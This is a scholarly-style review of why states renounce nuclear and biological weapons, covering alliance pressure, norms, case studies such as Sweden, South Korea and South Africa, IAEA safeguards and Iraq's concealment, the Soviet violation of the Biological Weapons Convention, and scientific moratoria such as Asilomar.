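In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy argues that reassurance alone is rarely enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. An ally in a dangerous place can never be sure that its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it will want a bomb however firm today's promise is. The protector has to threaten to leave if the ally goes ahead and promise to stay if it stops. This works better the more the ally relies on the protector's forces. Gerzhoy's best case is West Germany between 1954 and 1969, which he thinks gave up its nuclear ambitions because the United States made its military presence conditional on West Germany doing so.

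Miller accepts most of this but asks how much reassurance has to accompany the threat. West German interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Lyndon Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear fleet under joint control, so a promise of troops was evidently not enough. Miller also asks why an ally that could foresee the threat would start a programme, and answers that the United States had no reputation for punishing proliferators until the 1970s.

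*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) tests that answer using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the late 1970s Congress made sanctions against proliferators a credible threat. Since then, Miller finds, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting. Leaders who depend on the United States expect sanctions and hold back, so the states that go ahead are those with little to lose, and sanctions against them fail. Judging the policy only by the sanctions actually imposed therefore makes it look much less effective than it is.

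Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* describes the trend behind his argument about sanctions. Nearly a dozen states started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since. But most states also joined the NPT in the same period, suppliers tightened their export rules, and the Cold War ended, so the decline alone doesn't show that sanctions worked. Miller's stronger evidence is that states that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain.

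*The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) uses data on weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012. It finds that lasting peacetime commitments are the most effective way to get states to reverse course, while coercion sometimes works but often makes them try harder. This conflicts less with Miller's finding than it appears to, because the dataset covers only states that already sought weapons. It leaves out those that a threat deterred at the start, which is where Miller finds the effect.

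According to Debs and Monteiro, a protector can use threats to stop a weak ally from building a bomb, because the ally could not finish one without protection. A strong ally could continue alone, so the protector has to offer it more.

Pakistan is a hard case for the view that states abstain because a protector threatens them. Such a threat is credible only while the protector needs nothing more urgent from its ally. Pakistan was weaker than India and received American aid, which the United States cut off in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States resumed the aid because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. When it cut off the aid again in 1990, Pakistan could already make a bomb.

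### Coalitions that live by trade

The political scientist Etel Solingen explains the choice by domestic politics. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007) she distinguishes governments that rely on exports, foreign investment and access to world markets from those that rely on protected industries, the military and self-sufficiency. For an outward-looking government, a nuclear programme threatens the trade that keeps its supporters prosperous. An inward-looking government has less to lose and can use the programme to rally nationalists. Solingen's best evidence is the contrast between East Asia and the Middle East. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan built their economies on exports and have no nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Libya and Iran, whose rulers distrusted open markets, all ran programmes that alarmed other states.

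Debs and Monteiro object that Solingen's theory allows too many exceptions. Solingen accepts that an outward-looking government may still want the bomb if an inward-looking neighbour seeks one, yet South Korea has not built one in response to North Korea's. The theory also does not explain why some inward-looking regimes, such as China and North Korea, acquired nuclear weapons while Egypt, Iraq and Libya did not.

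The timing in South Korea also fits poorly with the idea that dependence on trade leads states to abstain. President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme while running one of the fastest export drives in history. Dependence on trade did not deter him, though it probably made the programme easier to stop.

### Leaders' ideas of the nation

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders want nuclear weapons. The exceptions are what he calls oppositional nationalists, who define their country against an enemy and believe their country is equal or superior to it. Fear makes them exaggerate the threat, and pride makes them confident that they can meet it by building a nuclear weapon.

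India's 1998 nuclear tests fit the oppositional-nationalist explanation well. India had tested a device in 1974 and then refrained from testing for 24 years. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose Hindu nationalist party had campaigned for a nuclear arsenal, took office in March 1998 and ordered tests in May, though the strategic situation had changed little in those two months. But P. V. Narasimha Rao, an earlier prime minister who was clearly not an oppositional nationalist, had nearly ordered a test in 1995, before American satellites spotted the preparations.

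Muammar Gaddafi's case is harder for Hymans's theory to explain. He sought nuclear weapons for most of his three decades in power, then gave up the programme in December 2003 without any obvious change in how he saw Libya. Sanctions had weakened Libya's economy, and the United States had just invaded Iraq. Debs and Monteiro object more generally that leaders' views of an enemy depend partly on what the enemy does.

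Hymans later argued that programmes since 1970 have taken very long or failed, often because dictators interfered with their own scientists. Debs and Monteiro reply that bad management explains delay, not a decision to stop. But delay gives other causes of restraint more time to take effect, since a threat may fade or an inspector may arrive before the bomb is ready.

### Norms against having the bomb

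Maria Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) starts from a change in how other states saw nuclear programmes. In the 1950s a programme was a mark of a modern country, but by the 1970s the NPT had made it something to hide. Rublee argues that the treaty persuaded some officials that weapons would not make their country safer, led others to conform because they cared about their country's standing, and strengthened the domestic groups that opposed a bomb.

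Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) concerns a different norm, the one against using nuclear weapons. She traces how American leaders came to treat using them as out of the question, even against enemies that could not retaliate in kind, as in Vietnam. That norm bears on abstention indirectly, because a weapon that no decent government could use is worth less to a state deciding whether to build one. It may still deter an attack, as the nine governments that have nuclear weapons evidently believe.

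Only North Korea has ever withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But states that never wanted a bomb joined most readily, so their later restraint may owe nothing to membership. Thirteen quantitative studies of the treaty's effect have produced mixed results, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, which examines whether statistics can settle the question.

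Debs and Monteiro are sceptical that norms explain much. Six of today's nuclear powers got their weapons before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa got theirs afterwards. They also think much of what Rublee calls persuasion was pressure from the nuclear powers. The two superpowers pushed for the treaty largely to keep the bomb from West Germany.

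### Seven states that held back

Sweden is probably the best evidence that norms can lead a state to abstain, because it was neutral and had no treaty ally to please. Its military wanted tactical nuclear weapons to stop a Soviet invasion, and in the 1950s its scientists were among the world's most advanced. The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation led the opposition to the weapons. The government postponed the decision while research continued. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended what remained of the weapons work in 1972.

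In Debs and Monteiro's more practical account, Sweden gave up the bomb once tensions in Europe eased and it realised that the United States would probably help it against a Soviet attack. The two accounts can both be true, since expecting American help made the moral argument easier to accept. Bergenäs notes that Sweden later joined every nonproliferation treaty and became a leading advocate of disarmament. But Cole warned in *Atomic Bombast* that the 1972 decision was closer to a moratorium than a permanent ban, because Sweden still had the technical ability to build a bomb. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Sweden applied to join NATO rather than pursue the bomb again, and membership replaced the informal protection with a formal guarantee.

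South Korea and Taiwan both sought nuclear weapons when American protection seemed to be fading. President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that Asian allies should provide the troops for their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew a division of some 20,000 soldiers from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee started a nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Washington warned him that the whole relationship was at stake, and in early 1976 he cancelled the purchase. South Korean interest revived when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground troops, a plan he later dropped. Baillie (2018), in *When Can a Nuclear Security Guarantee Prevent Allied Proliferation*, treats the period from 1969 to 1981 as a test of when guarantees work. Debs and Monteiro credit the renewed American guarantee for South Korea's restraint, while Miller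 credits the country's dependence on the United States. These explanations are hard to separate because Washington promised protection and threatened the relationship at the same time.

Taiwan's case helps to separate the effect of American pressure from that of American protection. The United States was moving closer to China and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the start of 1980, so it had little new protection to offer and relied on pressure, which Taiwan was too weak to resist. In 1976 and 1977 it made Taiwan stop work on extracting plutonium. Taiwan resumed in secret, and in 1988 a senior nuclear scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, fled to the United States with the evidence. Washington then forced Taiwan to close its research reactor. Threats were enough to stop the programme, but the United States had to repeat them and needed an informer to reveal the secret work.

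Argentina and Brazil had no close protector and didn't really need one. Both refused for decades to join the NPT, which they thought unfair, and both built enrichment plants outside international inspection. Their motives were mainly prestige, technological independence and suspicion of each other. Brazil could have produced weapons-grade material by the 1980s. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, its navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said that building a bomb there would be stupid because Brazil faced no threats (quoted in Debs and Monteiro).

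The military governments of Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate in 1980. The civilians who replaced them went further, and their presidents visited each other's secret nuclear plants. Brazil's 1988 constitution limits nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In 1990 President Fernando Collor symbolically closed a deep shaft that the air force had dug, apparently for a nuclear test. The following year the two countries set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A further agreement brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

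Solingen's theory explains the timing well, since both governments were opening their economies when they made the binding promises. Security explains why they gave up little by making them. The agency addressed each country's uncertainty about the other, the one thing that might have started an arms race. Bunk, an American history site, describes the early NPT as "more signal than barrier", but Argentina and Brazil had agreed to binding limits with each other before they joined it.

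South Africa went further than any of these states, building nuclear weapons before giving them up. Soviet-backed governments took power in Angola and Mozambique in the mid-1970s, and the United States would not help the apartheid regime. South Africa had made a nuclear device by 1979 and eventually had six. F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered the weapons dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993, after they were gone.

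When de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear weapons dismantled, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and a white government that wanted to end its isolation had good reason to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His critics add that he did not want to leave the bombs to Nelson Mandela's party. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021), which compares South Africa with Pakistan, France and Egypt, finds that security, domestic politics and norms each matter but that none is sufficient alone. De Klerk's decision also bound his successors more than it bound him. Mandela's government embraced the renunciation and made disarmament part of its foreign policy, although South Africa has kept the highly enriched uranium from the weapons, which is under inspection.

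Ukraine never built a nuclear weapon, but when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory. Moscow held the launch codes. To use the warheads, Ukraine would have had to take control of them and then maintain them without Russian help. In 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, financial help and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

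The memorandum promised no military defence, so it gave Ukraine much less than the United States gives its allies. Many observers conclude that other states will now want nuclear weapons. Gibbons and Herzog (2023) are more cautious, noting that alliances and other obstacles have stopped most of the states that started a nuclear programme. Ukraine has not tried to build a bomb, though hardly any state has had a better reason to. It relies on Western weapons and money, which it could lose if it started a nuclear programme, and Russia would attack as soon as it discovered the programme.

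### When would a norm be doing the work?

Nearly all these cases can be explained without norms. Showing that a norm mattered independently would require a state that continued to abstain after its original reasons for restraint had gone. It would have to face a serious threat, be able to build a bomb, and have no protector to deter the threat or punish it for trying to build one. Its officials' arguments would also be relevant evidence. If they estimated the cost every few years and rejected the bomb as too expensive, self-interest would be enough to explain their restraint. A norm would be more likely if the option never reached the cabinet, or if ministers refused it even when their own experts thought it would benefit the country.

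None of the seven passes this test cleanly, and the states with the strongest norms have mostly not needed to rely on them. Ukraine's original bargain has collapsed, but dependence on the West has replaced it as a reason to abstain. Sweden once counted on informal American help and now belongs to a formal alliance. South Africa comes closest, since the people who inherited the promise have treated it as a source of pride even though they did not make it, but they have faced no threat that a nuclear weapon would deter.

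The best statistical evidence suggests that states' restraint under the NPT depends partly on whether other members comply. Kaplow (2022) analyses data on nuclear weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and finds that members of the nonproliferation regime are more likely to pursue weapons when others have recently broken its rules more often. If members had fully internalised the norm, their behaviour would depend less on what others did. Long periods with few violations also make members more likely to comply, so restraint builds up over time, as each year with few violations gives every member more reason to expect another.

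### How renunciations weaken

Scholars have studied how norms spread much more than how they fail. Kuhn (2022) complains that scholars of arms control know little about what makes its institutions resilient. In the wider study of norms, Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn describe how a norm can fail when someone breaks it, nobody punishes the breach, and others conclude that they may do the same. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish arguments over how a norm applies from arguments over whether it is right. Open arguments over whether a norm is right are more dangerous to it than arguments over how it applies, which are normal and can even strengthen the norm because both sides accept it.

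By that standard reinterpretation should be fairly harmless, but it can also remove the substance of a promise without changing its words, as Japan's reading of "introduction" did. South Korea is another example. In a 1992 joint declaration with North Korea, it promised to forgo nuclear weapons and to have no plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The North broke the declaration long ago. In November 2025 the United States said that it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, and approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines. Neither would break the NPT, but together they would bring South Korea closer to a bomb than its 1992 promise allowed.

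Finland changed its law openly. Its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 banned nuclear explosives from the country. In June 2026, three years after Finland joined NATO and gained the protection of nuclear-armed allies, its parliament lifted the ban on importing, transporting and storing nuclear weapons, according to the Azerbaijani news site haqqin.az. Finland remains in the NPT and cannot own such weapons, but the repeal removed a commitment that went beyond the treaty. Commitments of this kind may be the first a state drops when it decides that its need for an ally's weapons outweighs its objections to them.

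When one country repeals its ban, politicians elsewhere can also cite that as a reason to reconsider their own. According to the same report, Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, cited Finland's decision and France's plan to enlarge its arsenal when he called for an open debate on nuclear weapons. States that drop a rule can make it easier for others to do the same, just as Finnemore and Sikkink's early adopters made it easier for others to adopt one.

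North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT is the most direct challenge so far. It announced its withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the decision one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it withdrew, claiming that only one day of notice remained, and in October 2006 it tested a weapon. The other parties have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons. On Panke and Petersohn's account, other states should have followed. No other state has left in more than twenty years, perhaps because the punishment was severe even though it failed, and few governments would accept North Korea's poverty and isolation in exchange for nuclear weapons.

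A treaty can also lose force without losing members. Kaplow (2014) observes that an institution may have poor compliance and still survive, with nobody trying to change its rules. NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed final document. The members scheduled the next one for April and May 2026. These conferences cannot change members' obligations, so disagreement there is weaker evidence of decay than a new weapons programme would be. The disagreement still matters for the bargain behind the treaty, because non-nuclear states have long complained that the nuclear powers are not keeping their promise to disarm.

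Restraint may also weaken slowly as the memory of nuclear attack fades. Finnemore and Sikkink think that a norm lasts once professional training and habit sustain it, but much of the feeling against nuclear weapons came from people who had seen what they do. Fewer than 100,000 recognised survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were alive in 2025, at an average age of about 86. It is hard to say whether their deaths will change policy, because no good study separates the loss of witnesses from everything else that has changed. South Koreans still have an enemy to worry about, and their support for a bomb has little to do with forgetting.

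Allies' loss of trust in American protection is the best-supported cause of the current unease. Dalton (2026) observes that many of the states now most likely to seek nuclear weapons are under the American nuclear umbrella. For decades, the worry was about states such as Iraq, Libya and Iran. He finds at least some public debate about getting a bomb in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, among others, all of them NPT members in good standing.

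The debate is most advanced in South Korea. Recent polls have found that about seven in ten South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk-yeol said in January 2023 that the country could build them if the threat from the North grew. That April, in the Washington Declaration, the United States offered closer consultation on nuclear planning and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. The exchange looks much like the one of the 1970s, and it worked for the time being. The public did not change its mind, but pollsters do not usually ask people to weigh a bomb against sanctions or the loss of the alliance.

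The war in Iran has added to the doubts. Noboru Yamaguchi, a retired Japanese general who advises the government, says in the Korea Economic Institute of America's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* that he no longer believes in any kind of deterrence. His view is not Japanese policy, but officials with his background have usually defended the umbrella.

American opinion is shifting as well. For *Friendly Proliferation*, Chevreuil (2026) interviewed 42 experts about the idea that the United States might accept or even welcome nuclear weapons in allied hands. Forty said that people in their circles discuss it often, though it was marginal in 2016. People who discuss the idea do not necessarily support it, and Dalton argues that Washington should make its policy clear because the consequences would be serious. But an ally that doubts American protection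 has so far also had to fear American punishment for seeking its own weapons. KEI's article suggests that South Korea and Japan could move more openly towards being able to build a bomb quickly if Washington stopped objecting.

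## Can a renunciation last when nobody can check it?

Every non-nuclear member of the NPT must let foreign inspectors count its uranium and plutonium. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature four years later, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The two treaties are fairly easy to compare, because each forbids a weapon that many members could make but lets them run a civilian industry based on the same science.

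### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A state that joins the NPT gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of all its nuclear material and a description of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit each new plant to check that it matches its description.

The next step is material accounting, which the IAEA treats as the most important measure. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should then hold 105 kg. If the operator measures only 104 kg, one kilogram is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes, the scales may be slightly wrong, or someone may have taken it. This is hard to judge at large plants. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1 per cent measurement error on that amount would come to 80 kg.

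Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. In one recent year the IAEA had 25,600 seals and 1,414 cameras in place. Its staff spent 14,066 days in the field, about ten for each of the 1,353 sites under safeguards.

Inspectors count fuel rods and containers, measure some of them, and compare the results with the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They can't measure everything, so they take a sample large enough to give a chosen probability of detecting a diversion. The IAEA's 2001 glossary of safeguards terms sets this probability at 90 per cent for high assurance and 20 per cent for low assurance. Inspectors also have to allow for deception. The IAEA's 2022 glossary mentions false records, dummy fuel rods, and material borrowed from another plant for the inspection.

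Finally, inspectors wipe surfaces and send the cloths to laboratories that can identify microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) describes working as an inspector in South Africa, where his team unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at an explosives test site. They traced it to a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium and contaminated one with the other.

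The IAEA plans all this around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a state to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a weapon. The detection goals in the table come from the 2001 glossary and apply where the agency has not yet ruled out undeclared nuclear work.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
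|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Either material inside irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

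A state with plutonium metal could therefore finish the parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to notice the metal missing. It would still have to assemble the weapon, but the response window, the time between discovering a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond, could be very short or nonexistent.

The quantities are also more lenient than they look. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's threshold is partly a budget decision, because the agency is already short of money and would have to inspect about twice as often if it also used 4 kg.

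Nuclear safeguards are possible because fissile material is scarce and leaves traces. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and plutonium hardly occurs in nature. A state needs a large, specialised plant to produce a significant quantity of either, and handling them leaves particles behind. Some researchers hope that advanced chips could play a similar role for AI.

### What Iraq hid before 1991

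Iraq belonged to the NPT, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. Douglas Hogg, a British minister, told Parliament that those inspections had not indicated any significant diversion, but that Iraq had got round the safeguards in seeking a nuclear weapon (Hansard, 1991).

Iraq hid nuclear work by doing it where inspectors did not look. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), from the University of Melbourne, describes a parallel fuel cycle close to the declared one. Much of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors were already visiting. Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the programme went undetected for a decade. American intelligence knew that a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was also producing uranium concentrate, but the IAEA did not, according to Kelley.

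After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of inspection reports, lists what Iraq's first declaration left out, including two plants for enriching uranium with electromagnets, the centrifuge sites and the centre for designing the weapon. Iraq buried the electromagnetic equipment, dug it up again and moved it around by lorry. When inspectors caught a convoy leaving a military camp by the back gate, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

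That September inspectors seized documents that described the weapons programme, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for several days. Iraq released many more papers in 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the programme, fled to Jordan. Kelley estimates that the inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995. Inspectors found no sign that Iraq had made a weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

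Iraq also tried to use the material that inspectors did count. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein started what NTI, an American non-profit organisation, calls a crash programme. His scientists tried to recover highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards. The next inspection should have shown that fuel was missing, but a government that expects war within months may not care much about getting caught.

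Verification is much easier when the state wants inspectors to succeed, as South Africa did. It let them visit its former weapons sites, though it had no legal duty to, and granted every request to see other places. Kelley's investigation of the weapons took about 30 person-days, though colleagues spent hundreds more on the uranium accounts. Even so, the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

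### What the Additional Protocol changed

In theory, the IAEA could always demand a "special inspection" of a suspicious place. Kelley counts only two minor attempts, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the agency has lost the right through disuse. Accusing a government in this way can cause a major crisis, so officials prefer to arrange an informal visit.

In May 1997 the agency's members approved a different remedy, the Model Additional Protocol. Under it, a state declares all its activities related to nuclear fuel, including some that involve no nuclear material. In routine work, inspectors could previously visit only certain "strategic points" in declared plants, according to an IAEA booklet. They may now go anywhere on a nuclear site and to other places that do, or could do, related work. Baute thinks these powers would have stopped Iraq from doing most of its secret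 work at Tuwaitha. He also thinks the agency could have spotted the programme in the late 1980s by comparing a fuller declaration with published reports and intelligence from other governments.

The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and 137 of them had both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) gives the same number for 2025 and says evaluations were continuing in another 63. So the agency can confirm the absence of secret work in fewer than half the states where it applies safeguards, and in the rest it can confirm at most what the state has declared.

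The IAEA cannot always verify even declared material. The European Union complains that the agency could not verify Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium in 2025 because Iran did not cooperate. That June, just before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants, the agency had estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains more than ten significant quantities. The inspectors had measured the material accurately, but they could no longer track it once they lost access.

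When inspectors lose access, a state that has kept its promise can also suffer. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for four years. Baute writes that while they were gone, foreign governments uncritically accepted the worst interpretation of vague intelligence. After returning, inspectors made 247 visits to 147 sites, and in March 2003 they told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded Iraq even though this finding was correct.

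### Nixon gives up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, because officials disagreed about whether the first announcement included them. The weapons he gave up had been in development since the Second World War, and the army's trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they would work on a large scale.

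The Nixon administration's review found little military use for biological weapons. They acted slowly and unpredictably, and the United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, lobbied his former colleague Henry Kissinger, who was Nixon's national security adviser. Biological weapons were also cheap, and Meselson argued that the United States had no interest in showing poorer states how to make a weapon that could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb.

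Nixon also had political reasons to give up biological weapons. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army site in Utah after a nerve gas test, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. He could answer some of this by renouncing biological weapons while keeping the chemicals the army was actually using.

The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of its main biological laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre. In 1975 the CIA's director told a Senate committee that agency officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. The quantity was small, but the public learned of it only after five years and a congressional investigation.

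### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The wording is sensible, because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines, but it means the same vessel of bacteria may be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. American officials knew they could not verify the treaty, but they accepted it because they had already decided to give up the weapons.

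The Soviet Union expanded its programme instead. In the early 1970s its leaders approved a plan to apply new genetic methods to weapons, and in 1974 they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Estimates of the programme's staff at its peak in the late 1980s, across military and civilian institutes, run to about 60,000. Some participants later said they had assumed the United States was cheating too.

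The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and several Western scientists, including Meselson, found that explanation plausible for years. Proof that satisfied Western governments came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

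Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they did not want to weaken him or endanger agreements on nuclear and conventional weapons. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and banned further work. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories. Russia later resumed denying that it had ever had an offensive programme. The US State Department maintains that Russia still has one.

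### Why the American promise held and the Soviet one didn't

Neither government was likely to be caught by the other, so differences in p, the chance of detection, explain little. The governments differed far more in what they expected to gain from breaking the promise. Nixon thought biological weapons added almost nothing to his nuclear arsenal, while Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that genetics would produce much better weapons than those of the 1960s.

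The internal cost of a secret breach, k, also differed. An American president who wanted to restart the programme would have needed money from Congress, a new plant, and hundreds of scientists willing to keep quiet despite an inquisitive press. The Soviet leadership had a censored press and a parliament that asked no questions. Its programme was also growing, so if it had stopped, thousands of people would have lost their jobs and several ministries their budgets. For the officials involved, keeping the promise may have been harder than breaking it.

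As an invented example, suppose both governments face a detection chance of 0.1 and a punishment of 12, so the expected punishment is 1.2. If the United States would gain 2 by breaking its promise, it will keep the promise as long as k is above 0.8. If the Soviet Union would gain 8, k has to be above 6.8. With no internal cost (k = 0), the Soviet Union would keep its promise only if the detection chance were more than two thirds.

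The Soviet case also shows why a single figure for p can mislead. If a secret programme has a 5 per cent chance of exposure each year, the chance that it is exposed within 15 years is about 54 per cent, but the state has its weapons for most of those years. By the time the programme is exposed, other governments may also have more urgent matters to settle with that state. In the Soviet case, this had made c in the inequality small by 1989.

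Two cases are too few to settle which of these differences mattered most, but the order of events offers a clue. The United States gave up the weapons for its own reasons before it signed the treaty, so its signature confirmed a decision it had already made. The Soviet Union signed without having decided to stop. There is little sign that its leaders ever meant to keep the promise, so this was not a commitment that weakened over time. In 1975, the only difference an outsider could see between the two signatories was that the Americans had destroyed their stocks and converted a laboratory to other work.

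### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the convention tried to fix the problem in the 1990s. After four years of expert studies and preparation, they began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by early 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a full draft. Under it, members would have declared certain laboratories and factories, accepted occasional visits to them, and been able to request an investigation of a suspected breach.

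The United States rejected the draft protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put defence research and companies' trade secrets at risk. American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits. Six weeks later the New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build a small germ factory from equipment available on the open market. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal. The best argument for a protocol was that other governments could not check this.

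Mahley still had a point about detection. Nuclear inspectors can check whether 8 kg of plutonium is missing, but biological inspectors have no equivalent quantity to look for, because living things multiply and a programme can restart from a very small sample. Most of the equipment also has ordinary uses, and staff can clean a plant before a visit. The proposed visits might have made it harder to hide 60,000 people in dozens of institutes, but they would have done little to expose a small team.

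Nothing has replaced the protocol. In December 2022 members set up a working group that is considering verification again. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to verify the convention, but he did not explain what the system would measure.

### When scientists stop their own work

Scientists have sometimes promised to limit their research without any state being involved. The best-known case concerns recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced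 the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

The pause lasted about seven months, and everyone who followed it could expect to resume work. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their members knew each other. The rules came under more strain once companies became interested. In early 1977, a group racing to clone the insulin gene at the University of California in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified. The group destroyed the material, but the public learned of the breach only when the journal Science reported it that autumn.

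The rule against heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo so that its descendants inherit the change, was meant to last longer. Scientists at an international meeting said in December 2015 that it would be irresponsible to create such a child before the technique was safe and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the journalist Antonio Regalado found documents online showing that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, was trying to create one. He Jiankui then announced that twin girls had already been born. Several scientists in the United States had known of his plans, and some had told him not to go ahead, but none had made them public.

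The rule survived because almost everyone condemned the breach. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. A third edited child was born in 2019, from a pregnancy that had begun before the scandal, and nobody has credibly claimed another since. But the temptation to edit embryos has grown. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would do research towards editing embryos to prevent disease. The same year, professional societies for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

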